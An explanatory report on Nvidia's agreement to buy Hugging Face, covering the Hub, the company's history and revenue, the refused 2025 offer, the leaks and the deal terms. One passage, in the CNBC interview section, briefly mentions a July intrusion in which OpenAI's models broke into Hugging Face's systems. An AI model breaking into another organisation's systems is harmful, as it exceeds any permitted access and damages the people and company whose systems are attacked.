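# Nvidia's $12.9 billion agreement to acquire Hugging Face

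## What Hugging Face is and how it grew

Hugging Face runs the main public website for sharing AI models and the datasets used to train them. Three French entrepreneurs, Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, founded the company in New York in 2016. On September 2, 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Regulators have not yet approved the sale, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027.

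People in the trade often call Hugging Face the GitHub of machine learning, after the website where programmers store and share code. The comparison holds up fairly well. Users supply nearly everything on the site, most of them pay nothing, and the company makes its money from the minority who pay for extras.

### Open-weight models

A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs become useful. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference.

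Developers can use a model through a company's service or download it and run it themselves. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on machines they control and sell access. The customer's program sends a request over the internet, and the company's machines run inference and return an answer. Because the customer never has a copy of the model, the company can raise the price, change the model or retire it, and the customer must send the company any data it wants processed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it, offline if necessary, train it further on private data, and keep it permanently, because its maker can't recall downloaded copies.

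"Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source", although the press tends to use the two as synonyms. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights but can keep the training data and training code secret.

Free models can be strong. In The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models* (2026), Wolf called GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, "surprisingly close" to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so. The people who make such models earn nothing when someone downloads one. Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, complained to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji*, a Fortune newsletter: "If I got a dollar for every download of Dolphin I'd be rich."

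### One model's path through the Hub

The Hub is Hugging Face's website and storage service, where people publish and download models, datasets and small applications. One example is Ornith-1.0-35B, a 35-billion-parameter model for writing software, which a developer called DeepReinforce released on June 21, 2026.

The Hub keeps each model in a repository, which is roughly a folder that records every change to its files. To create one, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the uploader chooses an owner (a person or an organisation), names the model, makes it public or private, and picks a licence, which can be left blank at first. In the simplest case, the uploader then adds two files, one containing the weights and a small configuration file that a program uses to set the model up. In its *Model(s) Release Checklist*, Hugging Face asks makers to give each set of weights its own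 repository, which matters for a release like Ornith that came in several sizes, from 9 billion to 397 billion parameters. The company also offers a tool that lets an AI coding agent do the whole upload.

Visitors to the repository first see the model card, a text file in which the maker describes the model. The card begins with a block of machine-readable labels. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* gives the example of CamemBERT, a French language model whose labels state its language (French), licence (MIT) and training dataset (OSCAR). Hugging Face explains that the labels let users filter the Hub's catalogue, display the licence on the page, and link to the training data if the Hub holds it. They can also link an adapted model to the original. But the card is optional and the uploader fills it in, so the catalogue's accuracy depends on what uploaders enter.

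DeepReinforce chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Other developers set narrower terms, and the Hub lets them require users to accept conditions before downloading a model.

Downloading a model usually takes one line of code. The user's program names the model, and Hugging Face's software fetches the configuration file and the weights. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the model's download count goes up by one each time a program loads the configuration file this way. Download counts are therefore an imperfect measure of popularity. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report*, a tally by the Hub user lvwerra (2026), lists 1.14 million downloads for Ornith less than four weeks after its release. That isn't a count of people, because a company that restarts its servers every night could add to it every night. In the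 same tally, Hy3, a 299-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, had only 11,800 downloads but twice as many "likes" as Ornith. Hy3 had been out for a shorter time and is far too big for most people's machines.

Other people then take the weights and fine-tune them, which means training the model a little further on a smaller collection of examples, such as legal contracts or text in a language the original handled badly. Many publish the result as a new repository. This process has no equivalent among closed models that stay on a company's servers. The most popular starting point is Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research (2026), quoting Hugging Face's own report on open models, reports 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the Hub, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day in the first seven months of 2026. Google's models have 82,506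 derivatives.

Some derivatives add no new training and only make the file smaller. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits, often four, but the model loses some accuracy. At four bits, a model with 7 billion parameters shrinks from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. Tencent published its own compressed versions of Hy3 within eleven days of the model's release. The third-largest source of derivatives on the Hub, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that specialises in compressed models and models ready for fine-tuning.

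The last step is deployment, which means running the model for use. The user can run it on a computer at home or in the office, on rented servers, or through an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access to them. Even an open-weight model can therefore be sold as a paid service. Large models need accelerators, which are chips for AI calculations. The most common are Nvidia's GPUs, which programmers control through Nvidia's CUDA software. A user who runs a model at home no longer needs the Hub after downloading it. Users who rent servers or buy inference may well do so through Hugging Face, which earns most of its income from these services.

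### What else Nvidia would get

The website is the best-known part of the purchase, but programmers may depend even more on Hugging Face's libraries, the reusable code on which other programs build. The most important, transformers, supplies the instructions for combining the numbers in a model's weights file, which is useless without them. It holds these instructions for many kinds of model in a common form, so a developer can swap one model for another without learning each maker's code. A second library, datasets, loads and prepares training data. A third, tokenizers, cuts text into the small pieces that language models work on, and Contrary Research's *Hugging Face* describes wide use of it by laboratories and businesses outside the company's own products. Nvidia would gain the staff who maintain the code and decide what goes into the next version, but it would not gain an exclusive right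 to use the code, since Hugging Face already gives it away.

A more recent arrival at Hugging Face is llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The programmer Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023. In its original description, he wrote that the goal was to run a model on a MacBook with 4-bit quantization. He admitted that he had "hacked" the program together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly, though it did. The software developer Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls running a model with 7 billion parameters on a laptop that month, and one with 13 billion the next morning. Gerganov's team also maintains ggml, the library that does llama.cpp's arithmetic.

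On February 20, 2026, the team moved to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF to ensure the long-term progress* (2026) describes Gerganov and colleagues as "joining" to support the community around the two projects, and calls the move a natural step because some of llama.cpp's core contributors already worked for the company. Willison, however, treated it as acquisition news. Hugging Face described transformers as the basic building block for defining models and llama.cpp as the one for running them locally. If the sale closes, Nvidia will employ the maintainers of both.

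The Hub also hosts Spaces, small web applications that let visitors try a model without installing anything. Hugging Face bought the French company Pollen Robotics and, as a side business, now sells cheap robots that hobbyists can program, including a 25-centimetre walking duck for $399. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports more than $5 million in sales of the duck in its first five days. The company has also trained models. For the largest, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, it worked with more than 1,000 researchers and used donated time on a French supercomputer.

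### From chatbot to hub

Hugging Face's first product was a chatbot for teenagers, so the founders named the company after an emoji, the smiling face with open hands. In the launch post on Product Hunt's *Hugging Face* page, Delangue described a bot that was meant to be "fun and emotional", with no ambition to give useful or accurate answers. By then, a few thousand teenagers had exchanged more than a million messages with it, and over 30% of users had expressed some emotional attachment. Delangue told VentureBeat in 2017 that the team had tried making the bot smarter and more accurate, but dropped the idea because it did not keep users coming back. The company then had five employees and $1.2 million from the investment firms SV Angel and Betaworks and the basketball player Kevin Durant. In *Becoming friend with an artificial intelligence*, Delangue (2017) reported that the count had passed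 20 million messages by December 2017. Cheddar covered the next investment, a $4 million round led by Ronny Conway of the firm a_capital, and Delangue said it freed the company from having to make money for a few years.

The chatbot never became the business, but in 2018 Hugging Face published code for building AI applications, which programmers adopted far faster than teenagers had adopted the bot. The timing was good because Google and OpenAI released BERT and GPT-2, language models that broke performance records, in late 2018 and early 2019, and outsiders struggled to use the code that came with them. Delangue complained to VentureBeat in 2019 that the big companies' research code was "extremely hard to use and not maintained". BERT's repository had 27 contributors, against 200 for Hugging Face's project. The startup mostly maintained other people's models in one tidy, current library.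 Lux Capital's *Our Investment in Hugging Face* describes that library, transformers, as the most popular open-source library in its field barely a year after its creation. Lux was not neutral, since it had just led a $15 million round in the 15-person company, but by then programmers had installed Hugging Face's libraries more than a million times, and Microsoft's search engine Bing was among the users. The other investors in that round included Betaworks, A.Capital, Richard Socher, who was Salesforce's chief scientist, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

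In 2020 the company opened the Hub, where its library could find models to load, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reportedly acquires AI project hosting platform Hugging Face for $12.9B* (2026). Within about a year users had put thousands of models there. The investment firm Addition led the next funding round, which raised $40 million in 2021, and Lux, A.Capital, Betaworks and Durant were among the other investors. Delangue talked to VentureBeat at the time about becoming a "counter-power" to the large cloud companies. Big technology firms had always shown interest in buying Hugging Face, he said, "but we believe it's good to have independent companies". The founders seem to have held to that view for some years, and reportedly turned down a large investment from Nvidia as late as 2025.

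Hugging Face raised about $100 million in another round in May 2022, an estimate that comes from subtracting the earlier and later rounds from Contrary Research's figure of $395.2 million for the company's total funding. The venture capital firm Sequoia, another backer, explained in *Partnering with Hugging Face* that it invested because the site had become the "default destination" for developers looking for new models, and researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere used it to distribute theirs.

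In August 2023, in its last funding round before the sale, Hugging Face raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion, more than double that of the year before. Salesforce led the round, and many of the other investors competed with one another. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), they included IBM, the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) Amazon and Google, and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. The actor Ashton Kutcher's firm, Sound Ventures, also invested. As long as all of them held minority stakes, none could easily steer the Hub toward its own products. Victor and Efrati, in *Salesforce Leads Financing of AI Startup at More Than $4 Billion Valuation*, reported a price of more than 100 times annualized revenue, which only makes sense as a bet on the company's position far more than on its sales.

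### Revenue, staff and users

Hugging Face only began charging businesses around the end of 2020. The State of AI (2026) cites Delangue's figure that 97% of users still use the site for free. The other 3% pay for several different things.

Some companies buy subscriptions to keep their unpublished models in private repositories on the Hub, with tighter security such as a log of who did what. Other customers rent computing power. With Inference Endpoints, a customer picks a model and Hugging Face sets up a dedicated machine to run it, adding hardware when requests increase. The Next Web lists prices from $0.03 an hour for an ordinary processor to $80 an hour for a cluster of eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Developers can also rent hardware for their Spaces by the hour. Through Inference Providers, Hugging Face passes requests to outside companies such as Together AI and SambaNova and handles the billing.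 It also has a joint product with Nvidia that rents out large groups of GPUs for a single training run.

Hugging Face's engineers had to build an efficient storage system to hold petabytes of other people's models, and selling space on it is now the company's newest business. In June 2026 the AI lab Arcee moved its files there from Amazon's storage service, in a deal worth several million dollars.

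All this brings in roughly $150 million a year, and the company has said that it is nearing profitability, Fortune (2026) reports. It is therefore not yet profitable, although a spokesperson said in 2021 that it had taken in more cash than it spent during the first months of that year. The $150 million is an annualized figure, which projects the current pace of sales over twelve months, and that pace has risen abruptly. Sacra's *Hugging Face* profile estimates about $30 million in August 2023, $53 million at the end of 2024, $81 million at the end of 2025, $100 million in June 2026 and $150 million in August. So Hugging Face has almost certainly never taken in $150 million over an actual year, and a third of the figure comes from growth in the two months just before the sale.

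Hugging Face has about 700 employees. Contrary Research listed 655 in January 2026, and Komo's *What is Hugging Face?* gives roughly 700 for April. The Next Web's figure of 250 looks outdated.

The usual source for the size of the Hub is *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the post in which Nvidia's chief executive announced the deal. He reports more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and says that more than 200,000 companies use the platform. Forlini's newsletter calls those companies "enterprise clients", but the Hub is free to use, and there is no reason to think that most of them pay.

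Nvidia's user and model counts are consistent with fast growth, since Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. Nvidia's dataset count is probably out of date and too low, because Hugging Face already had more than 500,000 public datasets in 2025 and its documentation now gives 1.5 million.

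## How the sale came about

Nvidia tried to buy a small stake in Hugging Face less than a year before it agreed to buy the company, but Hugging Face refused. The Financial Times reported the refusal in January 2026, citing people familiar with the proposal. According to OODA Loop's *Why AI start-up Hugging Face turned down a $500mn Nvidia deal*, a short summary of that report, Nvidia offered late in 2025 to invest $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion. Hugging Face had previously raised less than $500 million in total.

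At that valuation, $500 million would have bought about 7% of the company. All the investors in the 2023 round, at least nine firms including Nvidia, had together bought only about 5%. The new investment would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder, Forlini writes, citing the Financial Times, and the founders wanted the platform to stay independent. It is unclear whether Nvidia also asked for a board seat or a veto, the usual ways a shareholder of that size gets influence.

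The evidence for why the founders refused the offer is thinner than later coverage suggests. Hugging Face declined to comment on the offer. It told the Financial Times that it did not want a single dominant investor who could sway its decisions, but Gizmodo's *Nvidia Reportedly Stops Flirting With Hugging Face and Just Buys It* notes that the company was speaking generally. By late August, The Next Web's *Nvidia is reportedly in talks to buy Hugging Face for $12.9bn* was calling the refusal "a governance objection rather than a haggle over price". That may be right, but a company that expects to be worth more soon also has a financial reason to turn down an investor, and Nvidia's eventual price was 85% above the valuation in the refused offer.

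Hugging Face could afford to refuse the offer. In November 2025, at about the time it was made, Delangue told an Axios conference in New York that about half of the roughly $400 million the company had raised was unspent, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI model hub Hugging Face exploring sale at $13B valuation* (2026). In 2026 he said that the company had "only recently started to touch" the money from its 2023 round. The Next Web also quotes him as putting "long-term sustainability" ahead of "short-term profits or fundraising maximization", which is consistent with the refusal but harder to reconcile with the sale.

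At a press briefing on September 3, 2026, the day Nvidia announced the purchase, Delangue neither confirmed nor denied that the $500 million offer had been made. He told reporters that coverage of Hugging Face's fundraising can be "quite far from reality" because the company never comments on it.

### Delangue's account of the reversal

Delangue gave a fuller explanation that morning in a joint television interview with Huang. According to CNBC's transcript, *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), he said that over the summer the company came to see open-source AI as being at a turning point, where it needed "more resources, more scale, more visibility". Hugging Face therefore approached Huang and said it wanted to make open-source AI big. "And he told us, let's do it," Delangue recalled, and they had a deal a few weeks later. Huang likewise writes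 in his announcement that he is "honored that Clem came to me".

The two men told this story together, on the same morning, while they still had to persuade regulators, so their accounts are hardly independent. The story also suits them both, because a founder choosing a home for his company looks better than a chipmaker returning with a higher offer. Delangue may well have started the talks in the summer of 2026. But if the Financial Times is right, Nvidia had already approached Hugging Face in late 2025, so he had good reason to expect that it would be interested.

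Delangue's need for resources is the easiest part of the explanation to test. Hugging Face was in no danger of going under, with a couple of hundred million dollars in the bank and revenue close to its costs, but it was looking for help with its computing bills. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face explores a sale at a $13bn valuation*, it had recently asked OpenAI for $100 million towards them, about a quarter of everything it had ever raised. Delangue also told reporters that he wanted to grow from 18 million users to 100 million in the next few years, and that Nvidia's support gave Hugging Face "more chances to get there faster". Since nearly all users pay nothing, most new users would presumably add to costs well before they added to revenue.

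Delangue did not explain what he meant by visibility, but part of it may be political, since Huang has more access to politicians than the head of a 700-person startup. During 2026 the makers of open-weight models worried that officials in Washington would restrict them, partly because Chinese laboratories were releasing such strong ones. Delangue and Huang both signed an open letter urging the government to support open models, along with more than twenty other companies (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*). On CNBC, Delangue cited the letter as evidence that the two companies had the same mission, and he confirmed that it came out before their talks began.

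Quick also asked whether the intrusion disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, had prompted the sale and made the company want more financial backing. Delangue did not answer directly, but said the attack had shown why open models matter, because Hugging Face could not defend itself with closed ones and had to use open ones. His larger worry was that, with Anthropic expected to go public within months, everybody could end up renting AI from a few companies. He wanted to "double down" on the alternative, in which people can own and build it themselves.

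By his own account, the attack strengthened a belief he already held. Journalists have tended to give it a larger role. Forlini speculated that the publicity helped persuade Nvidia to make a large offer, while Gizmodo speculated that it might have made no difference to Nvidia.

### Salesforce and the other bidders

Huang told CNBC that his first reaction to Delangue's approach was "oh, no", because everything was going so well and he wished Hugging Face would stay independent. "But there are other bidders," he said, "and $12.9 billion is what it took to close the deal." Quick asked whether he had paid that much to keep other companies from buying Hugging Face. Huang said no, it was worth the money, and repeated that other companies were interested.

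As a bidder, Huang was well placed to know whether Nvidia had rivals for the deal, but he also had a reason to mention them. Nvidia's shareholders might question why it agreed to pay nearly three times Hugging Face's 2023 valuation, and competing bids would help explain the price.

The only rival buyer named publicly is Salesforce, the business software company that led Hugging Face's 2023 funding round, but the evidence is weak. On August 27, SiliconANGLE wrote that "it's believed" Nvidia joined the bidding after Salesforce expressed interest in a takeover, without saying who believed it. A week later, the same outlet wrote that Salesforce had "reportedly" tried to buy the company first, which appears to repeat the earlier claim. The claim is plausible because Salesforce knew the business well and already owned part of it. As a shareholder, it also stood to profit if another buyer won. Its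 investment arm, Salesforce Ventures, congratulated the founders on the sale and called the partnership "one of the things we're proudest of", but an investor would write that whether or not its parent company had just lost the bidding.

SiliconANGLE's order of events seems to conflict with Delangue's. When Quick asked Delangue whether he had gone to Huang first, Delangue said yes. Both accounts can be true if Salesforce approached Hugging Face and Delangue then took the idea of a sale to Huang before anyone else. Huang's remarks slightly support this explanation, because he mentioned other companies' interest while describing how Delangue came to him to talk about Hugging Face's next chapter. But Huang was speaking spontaneously and may have combined things he learned weeks apart.

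Hugging Face had also hired a bank to find out what buyers would pay. Sellers ordinarily do this, but it suggests that the story of two like-minded companies finding each other is incomplete. The public record doesn't show whether Delangue chose Nvidia early and used the bank to get a better price, or was still open to other buyers when the bank began calling them.

It also doesn't show how many companies made a firm offer, how much they offered, or what they would have promised about keeping the Hub open to everyone. Quick asked whether the other bidders included existing investors, which include Amazon, Google and Salesforce. Delangue replied that he didn't think it mattered much, and Huang said that only the winner mattered.

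Who the main alternative buyer was matters a good deal for judging the founders' choice. If it was Salesforce, which doesn't sell AI chips, the founders passed over a buyer with little stake in which chips people use and picked the one with the most. If it was Amazon or Google, which design their own AI chips, run clouds and develop their own models, Nvidia may have been the less conflicted buyer. The alternative buyer's identity may stay private because Hugging Face isn't listed. A listed company that sells itself normally has to tell its shareholders in a public filing how the bidding went.

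### Whether the two decisions fit together

The reason Hugging Face gave in January for refusing the 2025 offer seems to apply even more strongly to a full sale, because an owner can make decisions that a 7% shareholder can only press for. Under the 2025 offer, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm would also have remained shareholders, each with a motive to object if Nvidia tried to tilt the Hub towards its own chips. The sale would buy them all out.

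The need for resources doesn't fully explain the change either. The $500 million offer was for an investment, so Hugging Face would have had the money to spend. In a sale, the price goes to the shareholders, and the company gets whatever its new owner later decides to put in. Hugging Face may have been short of resources by the summer of 2026, but only about nine months earlier it had turned down more cash than it had ever raised.

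Still, someone could defend both decisions on the grounds that a full owner has more reason than a minority shareholder to look after the Hub. If Nvidia had bought its 7% and used its influence to favour its own chips, it would have kept all the profit from the extra chip sales but borne only a small share of the loss if developers had left the Hub. A full owner bears the whole loss. It can also justify spending heavily on free services that bring Hugging Face no income, as long as they lead people to buy more chips. But Nvidia's chip business is so much larger than Hugging Face that a modest gain in chip sales could outweigh serious damage to the Hub.

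At the September press briefing, Delangue said that Hugging Face had received "quite a lot of offers for acquisitions" over the years and had rejected them. He said that in the summer of 2026 "the planets aligned", and he and his colleagues became increasingly convinced that Nvidia "would be the perfect home for us". This doesn't really explain the change since January, when Hugging Face said it did not want any single dominant investor. Delangue gave reasons for trusting Nvidia in particular, such as the open letter and the many models it has published on the Hub, but he did not say why the general worry about dominance had gone away.

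He came closest on CNBC, where he said that the founders and the whole team would join Nvidia and continue to run a neutral platform independently inside it. So he still claims independence as a goal, but after a sale it would depend on how Nvidia behaves. In January it depended on who owned the shares, which outsiders can check and a company cannot easily reverse.

The founders may also have had financial reasons to sell. At the Axios conference in November 2025, Delangue said that the industry was in an "LLM bubble" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots) and that it might burst in 2026. Anyone who believed that had a good reason to accept a high offer in 2026. Hugging Face's annualized revenue had also just jumped by half in two months, which made it a favourable time to sell. Delangue cited neither reason, and there is no direct evidence that either influenced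 him. But they would explain why the founders refused at $7 billion and accepted at $12.9 billion, even if nobody's views on independence had changed.

### From the first leak to the announcement

The public learned of the sale in pieces over eleven days, almost entirely from unnamed sources. Business Insider first reported on Sunday, August 23, that Hugging Face was exploring a sale at $13 billion or more. SiliconANGLE's later articles date the leak to Monday, August 24, but that must be a mistake, since the site itself covered the story on Sunday evening. Reuters' *Hugging Face exploring sale valuing it at US$13 billion* also gives Sunday.

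Business Insider's sources knew on Sunday that a bank was approaching potential buyers, and they knew roughly what the price would be. They described the talks as early, and the report named no bidder. Three days later, another outlet reported both the buyer and the price. The earlier sources may not have been close to the negotiations, or the bank's wider search may have been at an early stage while the talks with Nvidia were well advanced. A leak like this can also help a seller by attracting more bidders, though nobody has shown who was behind it.

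At 6:26 p.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, August 26, The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the agreement. According to Jordan News' *Nvidia Nears $12.9B Hugging Face Acquisition*, Business Insider's sources said that the talks valued the company at more than $13 billion, but that the two sides had signed nothing as of that evening and the deal could still fall through.

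By Thursday many outlets had carried the story, which made it look better confirmed than it was. SiliconANGLE wrote that Nvidia had "clinched the deal". Gizmodo reported in its headline that Nvidia was buying the company, but cautioned in the article that the parties were still finalizing the deal and that it might fall through. All of this coverage relied on The Information's single source and Business Insider's sources, and the two outlets' reports differed on how far the deal had progressed. Nolan wrote that Fortune could not independently verify either report. The news agency AFP, in a story carried by TechCentral.ie, said neither company had immediately responded to its request for comment.

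The Next Web pointed out that Nvidia had said nothing about the report, although it had been quick in the past to deny reports it considered wrong. This was a reasonable hint that the report was true, though a company in the middle of a negotiation also has good reason to keep quiet. The same article advised some caution, since Delangue had talked of putting long-term sustainability first, and a sale to Nvidia would be "a fairly complete reversal" of that. Hugging Face did agree to the sale, which was a reversal of that position.

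In the days before the signing, Bloomberg reported that the two companies were in advanced talks and could reach an agreement as soon as that week. OODA Loop's *Nvidia Nears $14 Billion Hugging Face Deal This Week* summarises the offer as $12.9 billion for the company and possibly another $1 billion to keep its employees, or about $14 billion in all. Business Insider's sources, who repeatedly said more than $13 billion, may have been describing the same offer as The Information's source, who said $12.9 billion, but including the extra billion.

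The companies signed on Wednesday, September 2, a week after The Information reported an agreement. Its source was right about the buyer and the price, but the contract had not yet been signed. The two sides had probably settled on a price by August 26, while their lawyers were still working on the contract. Business Insider and Bloomberg were more accurate in reporting that there was no final agreement yet.

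Neither company publicly confirmed anything until the next morning, Thursday, September 3, about a week and a half after the first press reports. Huang's post went up just before 8 a.m. New York time, and within half an hour he and Delangue were on CNBC. Delangue said that Huang had joined a company-wide meeting a few minutes earlier and that everyone there was excited.

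## The price and the terms

Nvidia would pay about $11.9 billion to Hugging Face's stockholders and give up to $1.0 billion in shares to employees who stay, for the headline total of $12.9 billion. Some press reports put the price at $11.9 billion, which leaves out the employees' shares, and others at about $14 billion, which includes them twice.

The terms come from Nvidia's Form 8-K, which listed US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission to report important events. Nvidia filed it at 8:03 a.m. New York time on September 3, minutes after Huang, then its chief executive, posted the announcement. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B* (2026), an automated summary of the filing, and INDmoney's *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* both list the two sums separately. Neither sum is final, because the stockholders' payment of about $11.9 billion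 is subject to adjustments and the $1.0 billion is a maximum. In most acquisitions, such adjustments cover items like the acquired company's cash and debt on the closing day.

The double counting began before the signing, when OODA Loop's summary of Bloomberg's reporting described $12.9 billion for the company and perhaps another $1 billion for its staff. Either the sources misunderstood whether the $12.9 billion included the staff money, or the terms changed in the last few days. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* also adds the retention money to the price, but it starts from $11.9 billion, so its total of $12.9 billion is right.

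### The employees' share

The $1.0 billion is a retention programme, under which Nvidia promises shares to Hugging Face employees if they stay. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that it is for workers who join Nvidia. Split evenly among about 700 employees, it would come to roughly $1.4 million each. Nvidia will probably give more to the few engineers who maintain transformers and llama.cpp, because they would be much harder to replace than most of their colleagues.

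Technology companies often hand over such shares in instalments over four years. On that schedule, employees would receive an average of about $357,000 a year on top of salary, but Nvidia doesn't appear to have published the actual schedule. Employees who already own Hugging Face shares would also get part of the $11.9 billion.

US accounting rules treat shares that employees forfeit if they leave as pay for future work, not as part of the purchase price. So $11.9 billion is the better figure for the price of Hugging Face itself, and $12.9 billion is roughly the most Nvidia has said it will spend on the company and its staff together.

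### Cash or shares, and the missing terms

Stockholders would probably get cash, though there is little direct evidence. The summary on secwatch.observer uses the word "cash", but a language model wrote it, and the site tells readers to check the filing before relying on the summary.

In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases. It can afford the acquisition out of a few weeks' profit and is already buying back shares, so it also has little reason to issue new ones to pay for the deal.

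The type of filing doesn't settle whether Nvidia will pay in shares. A listed company must report a private sale of new shares on Form 8-K only if it amounts to at least 1% of the shares outstanding. Nvidia had 24.1 billion shares outstanding in August, according to its quarterly report (2026). *Nvidia Agrees to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion* (Raghunath, 2026) lists a closing price of $224 for September 2. At that price, Nvidia could cover the whole $11.9 billion with about 53 million shares, or 0.2% of the total.

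The filing helps explain why so few terms are public. When a US company signs an agreement that is outside its ordinary business and material to it, it has to file under Item 1.01 and describe the main terms. Nvidia instead used Item 8.01, "Other Events", which is for news a company chooses to report. Nvidia evidently concluded that a $12.9 billion purchase was not material to a company of its size.

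Outsiders don't seem to know the size of any break-up fee, which one side would pay the other if the deal collapsed. The fee matters most to Hugging Face, which could spend most of a year waiting for regulators and then have to carry on alone, with customers and staff who had expected a new owner. A large fee from Nvidia would compensate it for that risk.

The outside date, after which either company could walk away, doesn't seem to be public. Nvidia expects to close in the first half of 2027, so the date is presumably no earlier than the end of June, and companies usually leave themselves extra time.

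Huang has since resigned, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is now also interim chief executive. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) covers the November 17 earnings call, the company's first without him. The contract binds the company whoever runs it, and *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) still lists the acquisition among that day's results as an announced agreement.

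### The emoji in the price

Huang's announcement gives the price as exactly $12,930,300,000, even though one part of that sum can be adjusted and the other is only a maximum. The exact figure is almost certainly a joke.

Computers store every character, including emoji, as a number. Unicode, the standard that assigns these numbers, gives the hugging face the code U+1F917. The part after the plus sign is in hexadecimal, which counts in sixteens and uses the letters A to F for ten to fifteen. In ordinary decimal notation it works out as:

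1 × 65,536 + 15 × 4,096 + 9 × 256 + 1 × 16 + 7 = 129,303

The price is $100,000 multiplied by 129,303, the decimal Unicode code point of the hugging face emoji. *Hugging Face Easter Egg*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's website, checks the match with a few lines of Python and, in its title, treats it as a hidden joke. Neither company seems to have publicly confirmed that the match was intentional.

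Coincidence is a poor explanation, however. A price picked at random between $12.5 billion and $13.5 billion, rounded to the nearest $100,000, would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the emoji's code. The Information's source already knew the $12.9 billion figure a week before the signing, so the negotiators probably agreed on roughly that much and then adjusted the last digits. The joke is also a reason not to read much into those digits, and Nvidia will almost certainly end up paying a different amount.

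### Who would get the money

Some of it would go to Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, as SiliconANGLE points out, because they invested in the 2023 funding round.

The individual holdings of AMD, Intel and Qualcomm aren't public, but they invested in a round that raised $235 million for about 5.2% of Hugging Face. If the investors have kept their shares and nothing has diluted them since, 5.2% of $11.9 billion is about $620 million, or 2.6 times what they paid. That would be a return of roughly 30% a year if the deal closes in the spring of 2027. Split among at least nine investors, the $620 million averages less than $70 million each. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm might therefore each receive tens of millions of dollars, which makes no difference to how well any of them can compete with Nvidia.

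Nvidia took part in the same round (Tech.eu, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9BN, says report*, 2026). A buyer normally cancels the shares it already owns instead of paying itself for them, but it isn't clear whether the $11.9 billion includes Nvidia's stake.

Most of the money would go to earlier shareholders: the founders, the staff, and investors such as Lux, Addition and Sequoia. Hugging Face has raised about $395 million in total, so the payment to stockholders would be about 30 times what investors put in. The founders' stakes aren't public, but they are probably large because the company raised so little.

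### Whether the price is high

In *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, Stanciuc (2026) puts the price at about 86 times revenue, dividing the headline figure by annualized revenue of $150 million. The multiple is about 79 counting only what stockholders would get. Both multiples make the deal look a little less expensive than it is, because they use the pace of sales in August 2026, just after a sudden jump. Based on Sacra's estimates, Hugging Face probably took in about $90 million over the preceding twelve months, and the headline price is more than 140 times that.

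| Yardstick | Headline price, $12.93 billion | Stockholders' part, $11.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue in August 2026, $150 million | 86 times | 79 times |
| Annualized revenue in June 2026, $100 million | 129 times | 119 times |
| Valuation in 2023, $4.5 billion | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Valuation in the refused 2025 offer, $7 billion | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Nvidia's revenue, $1.27 billion a day | 10.2 days | 9.4 days |
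| Nvidia's net profit, $0.72 billion a day | 18.0 days | 16.6 days |

The daily figures divide Nvidia's results for the quarter to October 25 by its 91 days.

The stockholders' part of the price is 70% above the valuation in the offer that the founders refused in late 2025. Press coverage usually compares the headline price with the earlier valuations, and The Next Web calls it nearly triple the 2023 figure. The stockholders' part is the fairer comparison because those valuations covered only the company's shares.

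Revenue had grown faster than that. By Sacra's estimates, the investors of 2023 paid 150 times annualized revenue, and the Nvidia offer that the founders refused valued the company at about 86 times. The founders have now accepted 79 times, slightly less per dollar of sales than they turned down less than a year before. This is surprising, because a buyer usually has to pay extra for control of a whole company. It also weakens the argument that Nvidia won the founders over with an extravagant bid. They may simply have had a bigger company to sell, although Nvidia may also have doubted that the summer's jump in revenue would last.

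Even so, the price is very hard to justify from Hugging Face's own business. At ten times annual sales, a generous valuation for a healthy software company, Hugging Face would need sales of about $1.3 billion to be worth the headline price. That is nearly nine times the August figure. If annualized revenue kept growing by about half each year, as it did in 2025, reaching that level would take about five years.

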